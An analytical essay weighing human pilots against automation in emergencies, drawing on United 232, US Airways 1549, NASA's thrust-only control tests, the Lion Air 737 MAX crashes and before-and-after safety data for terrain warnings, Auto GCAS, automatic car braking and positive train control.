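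Controllers had intended the crew to use a runway almost 9,000 feet long. The aircraft came in instead towards a closed runway of 6,600 feet, and Haynes kept going because left turns were so difficult. In the last 20 seconds it was flying at about 215 knots and descending at 27 feet per second. Just above the ground the right wing dropped and hit first, and the aircraft broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, and 184 survived. (The official count is 111 deaths, because it classifies a passenger who died 31 days later as injured.)

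It is unclear why the wing dropped. Kolano, a technical writer for Flight International, attributed it to the pilots closing both throttles for landing. Damage to the tail was pushing the nose to the right, and only the difference in thrust between the engines had been holding the wings level. But Fitch believed he had added power just before the aircraft hit the ground, although Haynes and the copilot had both called for less power. If Kolano is right, the pilots' habit of closing the throttles, which works on normal landings, helped cause the crash.

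### Other pilots in the same emergency

The National Transportation Safety Board programmed a DC-10 simulator to match the damaged aircraft, using data from its flight recorder. Airline captains, instructors and test pilots then tried to land it. They could control speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent, but hardly ever all at once. The board called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event". It concluded that training would not have helped and that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway. It also judged that the crew had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

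These tests are good evidence that the emergency was as hard as it looked, since qualified pilots who knew what was coming could not land safely. They are weaker evidence of how much better Haynes's crew did than another crew would have. The report does not give the number of attempts or how many would have ended in a survivable crash. The real crew also crashed, though they reached an airport where firefighters were waiting. If touchdown was largely random even for skilled pilots, the same crew might have done much worse on a second attempt.

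In a 1991 talk at NASA's Dryden research centre, Haynes gave five reasons why so many people had survived, putting luck first, followed by communication, preparation, execution and cooperation. The luck included daylight, good weather and flat country below. The local hospitals were changing shifts, which gave them twice the usual staff, and the Iowa Air National Guard happened to be on duty at the airport. The other four reasons were things that people did. The NTSB also credited the teamwork training that United had been giving its crews for a decade. Nobody had trained these pilots to fly without controls, but they had learned to share work and accept help, including from a passenger.

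Leveson's third condition for a recovery is that the operator has an action available that will help. The crew had one only because the two wing engines were still running and were far enough apart to turn the aircraft, a use the designers had not intended.

Human error also helped to cause the emergency. The disk was made with a flaw in the metal, and a crack had been growing from the flaw for almost the disk's entire working life. United's inspectors missed the crack 760 flights before the accident, when it was nearly half an inch long. The official cause was that United's inspection procedures took too little account of human limitations. This supports the view that people make dangerous mistakes, but not the case for removing pilots, because an aircraft without pilots would have had the same disk and inspectors.

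Afterwards, the manufacturer designed a fairly simple valve that closes automatically when fluid runs low in one of the hydraulic systems. If the tail suffered similar damage, the valve would preserve enough hydraulic pressure for limited control of the aircraft, so a crew would not need to improvise as the Sioux City crew did. The regulator required the valve on every DC-10 by July 1991.

### Landing by thrust with a computer

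A few weeks after the crash, Bill Burcham, the chief propulsion engineer at Dryden, was on a flight to St. Louis when he thought of having a computer do what Fitch had done. He sketched the idea on a cocktail napkin, according to *Touchdown*, a history of the project (Tucker, 1999).

His team first tested how well pilots could fly with the throttles alone. In simulators and real aircraft of many types, pilots could roughly control the aircraft, holding its direction and its angle of climb or descent to within a few degrees. But *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) reports that it was "exceedingly difficult" to land safely on a runway that way. In a simulator, an experienced Boeing 747 test pilot with no practice at flying by thrust hit the ground a mile short of the runway, descending at 3,500 feet per minute.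 *Using Engine Thrust for Emergency Flight Control* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1998) presents this as typical of the difficulty.

They give three reasons. First, jet engines respond slowly, especially from low power. The engines on the MD-11, the DC-10's successor, need about five seconds to go from idle to roughly a fifth of full thrust. Second, thrust is less effective than the control surfaces at turning or tilting an aircraft. Third, the aircraft has natural oscillations that a pilot can easily make worse. These include the phugoid and the Dutch roll, in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock. At low speeds, even experienced test pilots had little success in stopping a Dutch roll with the throttles, because the timing has to be exact.

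A computer is well suited to this. In NASA's system, the pilot used the existing autopilot knobs to choose a direction and an angle of climb or descent. The software compared these with readings from the aircraft's sensors and calculated how much thrust each engine should produce. It also detected the start of an oscillation and made small, well-timed changes to suppress it. The manufacturer estimated that computer control would raise the damping of the phugoid from 0.02 to 0.55 and of the Dutch roll from 0.05 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 means that an oscillation never dies away and 1 means that it dies away without overshooting.

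On 29 August 1995, a NASA pilot used this system to land an MD-11 twice at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (Burcham, Burken and colleagues, 1997) describes both landings in detail.

| | United 232 | First MD-11 landing | Second MD-11 landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on approach (knots) | 215 | 180 | 175 |
| Rate of descent (feet per second) | 27 | 4.5 | 4 |
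| Position at touchdown | Slightly left of the centreline, right wing first | 25 feet left of the centreline | On the centreline |

On the first landing, the aircraft was descending faster than planned at 30 feet, and a safety pilot briefly used the normal controls to raise the nose. He did not intervene on the second. In November the MD-11 also landed while following the airport's radio landing beam, with nobody touching the controls.

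The comparison with United 232 favors the software, which was tested in easier conditions. The MD-11 was undamaged, its crew had chosen the day, and the runway was 15,000 feet long and twice as wide as usual. The hydraulics were still working in case the crew needed them, though on another flight the software flew the aircraft at altitude for 25 minutes with all the hydraulics off. In one test, NASA set the rudders slightly to one side to imitate United 232's damaged tail, and a pilot flew a well-aligned approach down to 200 feet before climbing away. Steering was sluggish in turbulence, and the same pilot, who was new to the software, had failed to line up properly on his first two approaches.

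Even so, this is strong evidence for the hazard view. The NTSB had found that training could not teach pilots to make this landing, and about five years later software made it look routine. In the earlier accounting, r_m, the share of disturbances from which the machine recovers, was probably higher than r_h for this type of failure. In one simulator test, the two crew members came from two of the companies involved, and neither had seen the system in operation. After losing all their hydraulics, they engaged the system by following a written instruction and flew back to Los Angeles. They descended to 20 feet, then decided to go around because the aircraft was floating too far along the runway.

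But Burcham had his idea after a crew had shown that the problem existed and that thrust could partly solve it. In July 1989 no airliner had such a system, and without pilots United 232 would almost certainly have crashed far from any runway. The case therefore supports replacing pilots' improvisation with software once engineers understand a failure. It says much less about failures that haven't happened yet. (NASA's software also left it to a pilot to decide where to go.)

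No airliner appears to have adopted the system. In November 2004, a year after a crew landed a missile-damaged cargo jet in Baghdad by thrust alone, Aviation Today's *Safety Throttles Only Aircraft Control* reported that the system's supporters were still urging manufacturers to install it. A 2021 blog post is titled *The Sad Demise of Propulsion Controlled Aircraft*. The most likely reasons it wasn't adopted are that it cost money and would seldom have been needed. The full version needs digital engine controls, which the DC-10 didn't have, and although Burcham's team designed simpler versions for other aircraft, certifying them would still have cost money. Total loss of flight controls was also very rare, and measures like the DC-10's new valve made it rarer.

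### An Airbus without thrust

US Airways 1549 took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009, with 150 passengers and a crew of five. It flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 3,000 feet and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The pilots landed it on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. Everyone survived, though a flight attendant and four passengers were seriously injured.

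The cockpit recording shows how quickly the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to decide. He took over the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, 12 seconds after the birds hit. At 22 seconds he began a distress call, saying they were turning back towards LaGuardia. Just under a minute after the strike, a controller offered him a runway there, and he replied that he could not reach it and might end up in the Hudson. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but ruled it out a little over two minutes after the strike.

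NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) records the captain's reasons for landing on the Hudson. Turning towards LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have nowhere else to land. He needed to be sure that he could reach the runway, line up with it, land gently enough not to break the landing gear and start a fire, and stop on the runway. The river was long, wide and smooth, and he was confident that he could land on it.

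Investigators tested this decision in an Airbus simulator in France. The pilots, who knew what was about to happen, made 20 attempts to turn immediately and reach a runway. The investigators discarded five attempts because of poor data or simulator faults.

| Runway | When the pilot turned | Usable runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | Immediately | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | Immediately | 6 | 2 |
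| Teterboro 19 | Immediately | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia 13 | After 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

An immediate turn succeeded in 8 of 15 runs. No real crew could have turned that fast, because they first had to realise what had happened and choose what to do. The 35-second delay allowed for this, and the only pilot to try it did not reach the runway. One run is too little evidence to conclude that every delayed attempt would have failed. But the odds were only about even with no delay, so they must have been considerably worse after half a minute.

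The tests therefore support Sullenberger's choice without proving that LaGuardia was out of reach. Even a pilot with a fair chance of reaching the runway should choose the river if a water landing seems more likely to be survivable, and falling short of LaGuardia could also have killed people on the ground. This argument rests on what he knew at the time, not on how the landing turned out.

### The Michigan planner

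A computer needs much less than 35 seconds. Ella Atkins, an aerospace engineer at the University of Michigan, had already worked with colleagues to develop a program for aircraft that lose all thrust, and she ran it on the data from Flight 1549. *Emergency Landing Automation Aids* explains that the program first finds the suitable runways within gliding distance. It scores them on features such as length, width and wind, then calculates the shortest path the aircraft could fly to the best one, using straight lines and circular arcs. If the aircraft would run out of height on that path, the program tries the next runway. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary computer.

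Atkins measured time from the aircraft's highest point, a few seconds after the bird strike. At 4 seconds, the program found a path to the best runway at LaGuardia, where the aircraft would land into the wind. At 8 seconds, that runway was out of reach, but the aircraft could still reach another and land with a tailwind. At 12 seconds, it could reach only a runway with a crosswind, with little height to spare. At 16 seconds, the program found no path. Atkins concludes that a return to LaGuardia was possible for about 16 seconds, and that the program could have enabled a safe landing there.

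The calculation is cautious because it assumes no thrust, though the engines were still producing a little, and ignores the extra distance the aircraft could have covered by slowing to its best gliding speed. It is also generous in some ways, since the program had no map of hills or other ground features, it assumed a constant wind, and Atkins had to estimate the aircraft's drag. The paper reports no flights along these paths, even in a simulator. In the official tests, trained pilots who turned at once still failed to land at LaGuardia in 6 of 13 attempts.

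A pilot would also have to accept the plan in time. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can't properly check a computer that decides faster than a person can. If the pilot spent eight seconds looking at the first plan, the aircraft could no longer follow it. The program could offer another, but after two or three rounds the choice would be gone. A computer authorized to turn the aircraft without approval would avoid the delay, but it would also have to assess the engines correctly. Atkins proposed that it detect the emergency when the throttles were set for thrust and the engines produced none. On this flight the engines still produced some, and Skiles thought for a while that the left one might be usable.

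The program would not have helped with the landing that actually took place. It had a list of runways but no data on the river, so once the runways were out of reach it could only report that the aircraft had to land somewhere else. A machine that replaced the crew would have needed some way to choose between a river and a city. Atkins describes the crew's ingenuity as a clear example of the value of human pilots, and she designed the program to advise pilots, who would accept or reject its plans.

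Unlike NASA's software, the Michigan program predated the emergency. Atkins's group wrote it in 2004 and 2005, and for this test she changed only the figures for how the Airbus glides. Losing both engines was foreseeable, and somebody had already programmed a response, so Flight 1549 is a weaker example than United 232 of people coping with something no designer had imagined. Airbus, however, had assumed when it wrote its checklist for a double engine failure that the failure would happen above 20,000 feet, and had not considered a checklist for low altitude.

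### Dividing the credit

Sullenberger became a celebrity, perhaps partly because of attribution bias, but several other people and circumstances also contributed to the outcome. Skiles had just finished his Airbus training. He told investigators that this was why he knew at once that the instructions for this failure were in the printed handbook, not on the cockpit screen, and he found the page quickly. This saved time but probably didn't change the outcome, because the checklist was mainly for restarting the engines, and the geese had damaged them too badly.

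Departing from the order of the checklist may have mattered more. Sullenberger almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. This was the eleventh step on the list, and the crew ran out of time after the ninth. The electricity kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which protects against stalling. This is the sort of adjustment that supporters of the resilience view have in mind, and its benefit came through the automation.

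The NTSB attributed the success of the water landing mostly to fortunate circumstances, including a very experienced crew. It was daylight, visibility was good and the water was calm. The aircraft carried slides that doubled as rafts, although the rules did not require them on that route. Ferries were close enough to start picking people up from the wings and rafts within minutes, which mattered a great deal in January. At night, or farther from the ferries, the same decisions and flying could have ended with many deaths.

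The argument about how much credit the aircraft deserved began with William Langewiesche, a writer and pilot, whose book *Fly by Wire* came out later in 2009. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces and block commands that would stall the aircraft. Langewiesche argued that the A320's designers deserved more of the credit, because the computers kept the glide steady while Sullenberger worked out where to go. But in a passage that Atkins quotes, he complains that the computers did not help with the crew's hardest decision, even though they had all the information needed to suggest a runway within gliding distance.

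Sullenberger replied that Langewiesche had greatly overstated the importance of fly-by-wire. He has also said that it hindered him just before touchdown, when a pilot raises the nose to slow the descent. He pulled the stick back, but the computers limited how far the nose came up, and he believes he could otherwise have hit the water more gently.

Both views have some evidence behind them. The computers did weaken his nose-up commands in the last seconds, and NTSB recommended that pilots learn about such limits. But he also thought he had stayed safely above the minimum recommended speed, about 145 knots with the flaps out, while the flight recorder shows that his speed fell to about 125 by touchdown. NTSB concluded that his difficulty holding his intended speed made it harder to raise the nose and contributed to the hard impact. At such a low speed, the protection let him pull the stick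 all the way back without stalling, and a stall just above the river could have been much worse than a hard landing.

The touchdown was probably not the exceptional part of Sullenberger's performance. Investigators had pilots attempt water landings in the simulator, aiming to meet the water at the half-degree angle that Airbus had assumed when it certified the aircraft. In 11 of the 12 usable runs, the aircraft came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Sullenberger's angle was 3.4 degrees, near the steep end of that range. The one pilot who did better was an Airbus test pilot, who came in fast, levelled off just above the water and let the speed drop. So the A320's structure had to withstand a harder landing than its designers had planned for, as it probably would have with most other pilots. Repeating these runs with the stall protection switched off would show how much the computers helped.

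## What collections of successful recoveries can show

The crews of United 232 and US Airways 1549 became famous because so many of their passengers survived. Crews that fly just as well but crash with no survivors rarely receive awards. Collections of successful recoveries therefore suffer from survivorship bias. Such a collection would be full of good flying whether crews recovered from 90% of emergencies of some kind or only 10%. A successful recovery shows that people can handle a particular emergency, but estimating how often they do requires counting the failures too.

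### Fourteen accidents that could have been worse

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration, examined 14 airline accidents between 1988 and 2018 in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. The accidents came mainly from the agency's database of lessons from past accidents and from the winners of the Air Line Pilots Association's airmanship awards, so the study could include only flights that had ended fairly well.

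The study classifies the crews' actions by Rasmussen's three levels of performance. At the lowest level, a pilot acts almost automatically, as in routine flying by hand. At the next, the pilot applies a known rule, such as the checklist for an engine failure. At the highest, no rule fits and the pilot has to work out a plan on the spot. The study lists only adapted procedures and invented solutions, not routine flying or plain checklist work.

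One adaptation came after an Air France A380 lost the front of an engine. The flight computer calculated an altitude at which the other three engines should have held the aircraft's speed, but it didn't allow for the drag of the wreckage. The captain kept descending in steps until the speed stopped falling. In one invention, a Scandinavian Airlines captain who had lost both engines to ice deliberately flew into the tops of pine trees to slow his descent, and all 129 people on board survived. When a British Airways 777 lost thrust just before landing at Heathrow, its captain partly retracted the flaps to stretch the glide. The aircraft cleared an antenna array and came down about 330 metres short of the runway, and nobody died.

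The study lists at least one invented solution in 12 of the 14 accidents, but some are modest. One crew used hand signals because the cockpit was too noisy to talk, and another photographed a broken engine. A program could also have handled some of the adaptations. For example, a rule to descend until the speed holds steady is easy to write once somebody has thought of it.

Sarter and colleagues report that in half the accidents, the two pilots needed help from others who happened to be on board. On the Scandinavian flight, an off-duty captain hurried to the cockpit and extended the flaps gradually. The airline's checklist gave no speeds or flap settings for landing that aircraft without engines, but he had once written his own for a similar type. On a Qantas A380 with a shattered engine, five pilots shared the work of handling more than 50 failures.

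"Needed" is probably too strong for some of these cases. The Air France pilots called in a colleague from the crew rest station to help assess the damage, but they might have managed without him. Long flights also routinely carry relief pilots, so their presence was not always luck. Even so, the collection is weaker evidence about an ordinary crew of two, because some of the recoveries involved three or more people.

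The study excludes the crews' mistakes by design. On American Airlines 1400, investigators found that the pilots had prolonged an engine fire by interrupting an emergency checklist for nonessential tasks. Air Transat 236, which had a fuel leak over the Atlantic, could also go into a collection of pilot errors. Its crew tried to correct a fuel imbalance by moving fuel from the good side to the leaking side, and lost that fuel too. The captain skipped a fuel-leak procedure because it would have meant losing altitude, and the study counts this as a useful adaptation. Both engines eventually stopped, and he glided to a safe landing in the Azores.

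Many of the pilots were calm, optimistic or trained in the military. Sarter and colleagues accept that they would need to study more accidents to show that military experience helps. They would also need to know how common it is among pilots whose emergencies ended badly.

### Five double engine failures

In a second, smaller analysis, the researchers compared three of their successful cases with two fatal accidents in which the aircraft also lost power from both engines.

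| Flight | Altitude when power was lost | Pilots involved | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | 16,500 feet | 3 | 0 of 45 |
| Air Transat 236 | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 2 | 0 of 306 |
| Scandinavian 751 | About 3,000 feet | 3 | 0 of 129 |
| Tuninter 1153 | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 2 | 16 of 39 |
| TransAsia 235 | About 1,500 feet | 2 and an observer | 43 of 58 |

Sarter and colleagues conclude that good communication and calm distinguished the successful flights. The Tuninter crew lost time because a controller's English was poor, and one pilot began praying. The TransAsia crew acted without checking each other's decisions and sent a distress call only about a minute before the crash.

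Five cases can suggest such explanations but can't test them. A factor unrelated to the outcome but present in three of the five flights has a one in ten chance of matching the three good outcomes. The researchers compared seven factors, so one match by chance would not be surprising. They also knew how each flight had ended when they judged how well people had communicated, though they rated communication within the Tuninter crew as good. Both fatal flights were in ATR 72 turboprops, while the other three were in jets.

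TransAsia 235 doesn't really belong with the others. Shortly after take-off, a fault made the automatic system stop one engine from producing thrust, and the crew then shut down the other engine, which was working. Airliners are designed to keep flying on one engine, so the crew turned an emergency that pilots train for into an almost hopeless one. In the earlier accounting this is a failed recovery, and it shows why some designers would like a machine to handle engine failures. An observer was also in the cockpit and the mistake still happened, so an extra person doesn't always help.

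### The record of flying on thrust alone

A better comparison starts from a type of emergency and includes every known case, whatever the outcome. NASA engineers did roughly this for aircraft that had lost their normal flight controls. *Simulator Evaluation of Simplified Propulsion-Only Emergency Flight Control Systems on Transport Aircraft* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1999) reports at least ten aircraft in 25 years whose crews had resorted to engine thrust for control. Most crashed, and more than 1,100 people died.

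That total reaches 1,100 only if it includes the 346 people who died when a DC-10 crashed near Paris in 1974, little more than a minute after losing a cargo door, and that crew had almost no time to try anything. *Manual Manipulation of Engine Throttles for Emergency Flight Control* (Burcham, Fullerton and Maine, 2004) gives the longer list, with 16 entries that include bombers and fighters, but it covers cases in which pilots could have used the throttles as well as cases in which they did. Many of the aircraft on it still had some working controls.

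Three airliners on the list had lost all hydraulic power to their controls: Japan Airlines 123, United 232 and a DHL cargo flight. Japan Airlines 123, a Boeing 747, lost most of its tail fin in 1985. Its crew used the engines to keep it in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. A missile hit the DHL flight over Baghdad in 2003. Its crew of three landed on the runway, veered off it and survived.

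One crew in three got everyone down alive, a much lower success rate than Sioux City or Baghdad alone would suggest. That rate fits the poor results of NASA's tests of landing with only the throttles. The DHL crew at Baghdad also had advantages. Aviation Today points out that the A300 responds unusually well to changes in thrust, and that the missile struck in daylight and clear weather.

Pilots in the later cases had learned from the earlier ones, so the three cases are not independent. Dennis Fitch, who worked the throttles on United 232, had wondered after the Japanese crash whether thrust alone could control an aircraft, and had practised it in a simulator. The DHL captain knew about United 232. This is good evidence for the resilience view's claim that operators learn, and it suggests that later crews may succeed more often than the first crews to face a problem. However, three flights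 are too few to show a trend.

The low rate of success weakens the argument that pilots can be relied on when everything else fails. It isn't a reason to remove the pilots from those aircraft, which had no software that could fly by thrust.

### The same aircraft on consecutive days

In October 2018, two Lion Air crews in Indonesia faced the same fault in the same Boeing 737 MAX within a day. Engineers in Denpasar had replaced a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, which activated MCAS, software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal part of the tail when the angle appears dangerously high. Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS.

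On the evening of 28 October, the crew of flight 043 judged that the captain's instruments were unreliable, and the copilot flew the plane. After three unwanted nose-down movements, they switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail, according to Aviation Safety Network. They continued to Jakarta with a stall warning shaking the captain's control column the whole way. News reports later credited a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit with working out what to do.

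The next morning, flight 610 took off from Jakarta with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times in a little over five minutes, using a switch that raised the nose. Meanwhile, the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist on unreliable airspeed, and controllers kept giving them new headings. Neither pilot switched off the motor. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer made shorter corrections that didn't cancel the software's, and about a minute later the aircraft hit the sea. All 189 people on board died.

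A retired American investigator, quoted by Fortune (2018), wanted to know why one crew could cope and the next could not. The aircraft, the airline and the fault were the same, so they can't explain the difference. But flight 043 had a third pilot, who had less to do than the other two and could watch what was happening. Its captain had also handed over the controls early, which freed him to think, whereas the captain of flight 610 was busy holding the nose up for most of the flight. Two flights are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, or whether the crew of flight 043 were simply better.

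Lion Air flights 043 and 610 show that the fault was survivable, but that a qualified crew could not be counted on to survive it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the tail's movement as a known type of failure and cut power to the motor driving it. In March 2019 a similar fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. That crew did cut the power, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed and apparently switched the motor back on. All 157 people on board died. Someone who knew only about flight 043 might have concluded that Boeing's assumption was safe.

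The recovery may even have helped to hide the danger. The crew of flight 043 reported that their speed and altitude readings disagreed, but not that the stall warning had been active or that they had switched off the motor. An engineer in Jakarta cleaned out the units that measure air pressure, which were unrelated to the faulty sensor, and the aircraft went back into service. Because the report was incomplete, the next crew had to discover the problem themselves.

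### A computer's faulty commands

Software also caused the emergency on Qantas 72, one of the 14 saves. The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth in 2008 when one of three units supplying flight data began sending false values, according to the Australian investigators' final report, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011). The flight control computers responded by pushing the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt, many of them thrown around the cabin.

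The aircraft fell 650 feet before the crew returned it to its altitude, then fell 400 feet in a second dive a few minutes later. Sarter and colleagues credit the captain with flying by hand instead of engaging the second autopilot, which let him react faster to the second dive. He also used the first officer's display because he doubted his own, and descended cautiously in wide turns in case the aircraft dived again. These were sensible decisions, but nobody knows how far the aircraft would have fallen without them, or what other crews would have done.

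*Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, by flyingpenguin, quotes the Australian report as saying that this was the only known case of this software failure in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. Airbus then redesigned the calculation. Investigators could say how rarely the computers had failed in this way, but they had no similar figure for how often pilots recover from such a failure, because only this crew had faced one.

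### Fukushima Daini

Outside aviation, a notable recovery took place at Fukushima Daini, a nuclear plant a short way down the coast from the one that melted down in March 2011. Its four reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled the seawater cooling of three of them. About 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in roughly 30 hours to power replacement pump motors. They changed their plan partway through, when pressure began to rise faster in a different reactor from the one they had expected to reach its limit first. By the morning of 15 March, all four reactors were cold and stable.

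No automatic system at the plant could have done this work, and it is hard to imagine a designer building one in advance. But the better outcome doesn't show that Daini had better operators than its neighbour. The same company ran both plants. Daini kept one of its outside power lines, so its control rooms still had working instruments and its workers had electricity to bring to the pumps, while the operators at the other plant had lost both.

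## Safety records before and after machines took over a task

The strongest evidence that human operators are a hazard comes from machines that do one narrow job people used to do alone, such as braking before a collision. Researchers can compare accidents with and without such a machine, which they can't do for a single event such as a famous landing. The comparisons vary widely in quality, but most favour the machine.

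### Terrain warnings in airliners

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground without realising how close it is. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. According to Aviation Today's *Terrain Avoidance Technology* (2006), its crew had mistakenly selected a flight path angle, and the control for the rate of descent was right beside it. Chapanis had found that B-17 pilots similarly confused the controls for the flaps and wheels.

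In the early 1970s Don Bateman, an engineer at Bendix, linked a radio altimeter to a recorder that played warnings such as "Pull up" as an aircraft got closer to the ground. A radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below, so the device could warn too late of a steep mountain ahead. Newer systems use GPS and a stored terrain map to check for high ground along the flight path. The FAA (2000) required them on American turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats.

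NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, a guide from the American business aviation association, cites an Airbus study that found airlines had 0.18 of these accidents per million flight hours in 1999 and 0.02 in 2019, a fall of 89%. NBAA (2026) gave the fall as 98% over two decades. Such accidents are now so rare that one more or less in the final year can change the percentage noticeably.

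This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and airlines made other improvements in the same years, including better cockpit displays. Comparing aircraft with and without the device helps a little. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of US regulators and industry, reported in *SE001*, from about 2006, that no American aeroplane with the newer system had yet had such an accident. *Did Technology Improve Safety?*, an academic study, found that most of these accidents involved general aviation, where not every aircraft was required to carry a warning system. But private pilots also fly lower, with less training and often alone, so the device can't explain the whole difference.

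For a warning to work, the crew also has to act on it. An expert quoted by NBAA (2026) says current designs give enough notice and the main limitation is how crews respond. From 2017 to 2025, 38 turbine aircraft flew into terrain, killing 114 people. NBAA is surveying pilots to find out why so many don't respond to the alerts.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a terrain map to predict where the aircraft is heading. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up without relying on the pilot to respond. It does this at the last moment that will still prevent a crash, and the pilot can override it.

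Fighter pilots especially need this because hard turns can make them lose consciousness and they may fixate on a target during an attack. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to hitting the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the same laboratory, gives the same figure for pilot deaths but puts the share of aircraft losses at only 26%.

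The Air Force began fitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system to F-16s in September 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, comes from the page *Auto GCAS* by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

These counts are better evidence than most collections of saves because the designers required the system to activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. An activation therefore suggests that the pilot had run out of time. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one case in which a pilot from an allied country had passed out during a training manoeuvre. It is very unlikely that he would have recovered on his own.

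The number of saves is also plausible given earlier losses. The Air Force had 34 F-16 ground collisions from 1992 to 2004, or 2.6 a year, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Defence Blog reported that by May 2020 the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had saved nine aircraft, or about 1.6 a year. A count of 15 a year would suggest that the system was pulling up when it didn't need to.

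The counts still include only successes. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from aircraft hitting the ground, but checking that figure would require knowing how many equipped aircraft crashed anyway.

### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking detects a vehicle ahead and brakes if a collision looks likely. The newest large American estimate of its effect comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of car manufacturers and NHTSA. Nine manufacturers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and MITRE linked these records to police reports from 16 states.

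The researchers didn't know how far each car had been driven, so they needed another measure of exposure to traffic. They used the number of times that another vehicle hit the car from behind, which should rise with driving but depend little on the car's own braking system. Let S be the number of cars that hit the vehicle ahead and C the number that another vehicle hit from behind. Then:

reduction = 1 − (S/C with automatic braking) ÷ (S/C without it)

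If cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hits them, and cars with it do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. The study also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit, the model year and other differences.

| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with automatic braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
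| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

The method would exaggerate the benefit if sudden automatic braking made cars more likely to be hit from behind, because that would raise C. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this with odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles. Per mile driven, other vehicles hit cars with automatic braking no more often than cars without it, and perhaps less often. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a reduction of 50% using mileage instead of C, compared with 48% using the usual method.

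Neither method fully accounts for the possibility that careful drivers chose cars with automatic braking, because a careful driver seldom hits the car in front but can still get hit. But the estimated reduction rose from 45.5% for 2015–2017 models to 51.6% for 2021–2023 models, when most new cars had the system and buyers had less choice. So careful buyers probably explain only a small part of the effect.

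The benefit is much smaller for other kinds of crash. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes with them by 8.5%. Lane departure warnings had no clear effect on crashes in which a car ran off the road, while systems that also steered the car back reduced them by about 5%. Intervening may therefore work better than warning, although the confidence intervals overlap and many drivers switch lane systems off.

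Automatic braking also has trouble in some of the conditions in which drivers do. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic braking made up a larger-than-expected share of the cars that hit the vehicle ahead on curves, on wintry roads, and when the driver was older. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large manufacturers' deadline for meeting a stricter braking standard from 2029 to 2031. The agency's administrator said in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. NHTSA also asked for data on cars braking when nothing is in the way, which can itself cause crashes.

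These problems concern a tougher standard than the one most cars now meet. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to put at least basic automatic braking on 95% of their new American cars, vans and pickups. Halving the most common mistakes behind one type of crash across a national fleet is a large achievement, and no campaign to make drivers pay attention has a comparable record in this evidence.

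### Positive train control

American railways have a system called positive train control that can stop a train when its crew does not. It combines radio links with computers that track the speed limits and where the train is allowed to go, and it applies the brakes if the train is about to break those limits. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control* (2021) lists four kinds of accident the system should prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a section of track where people are working, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position.

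The National Transportation Safety Board had spent decades asking for positive train control. Congress required it on many lines only after a commuter train hit a freight train at Chatsworth, California, in 2008, killing 25 people. By the end of 2020 the system covered 57,536 miles of track. Courthouse News put the cost at roughly $15 billion.

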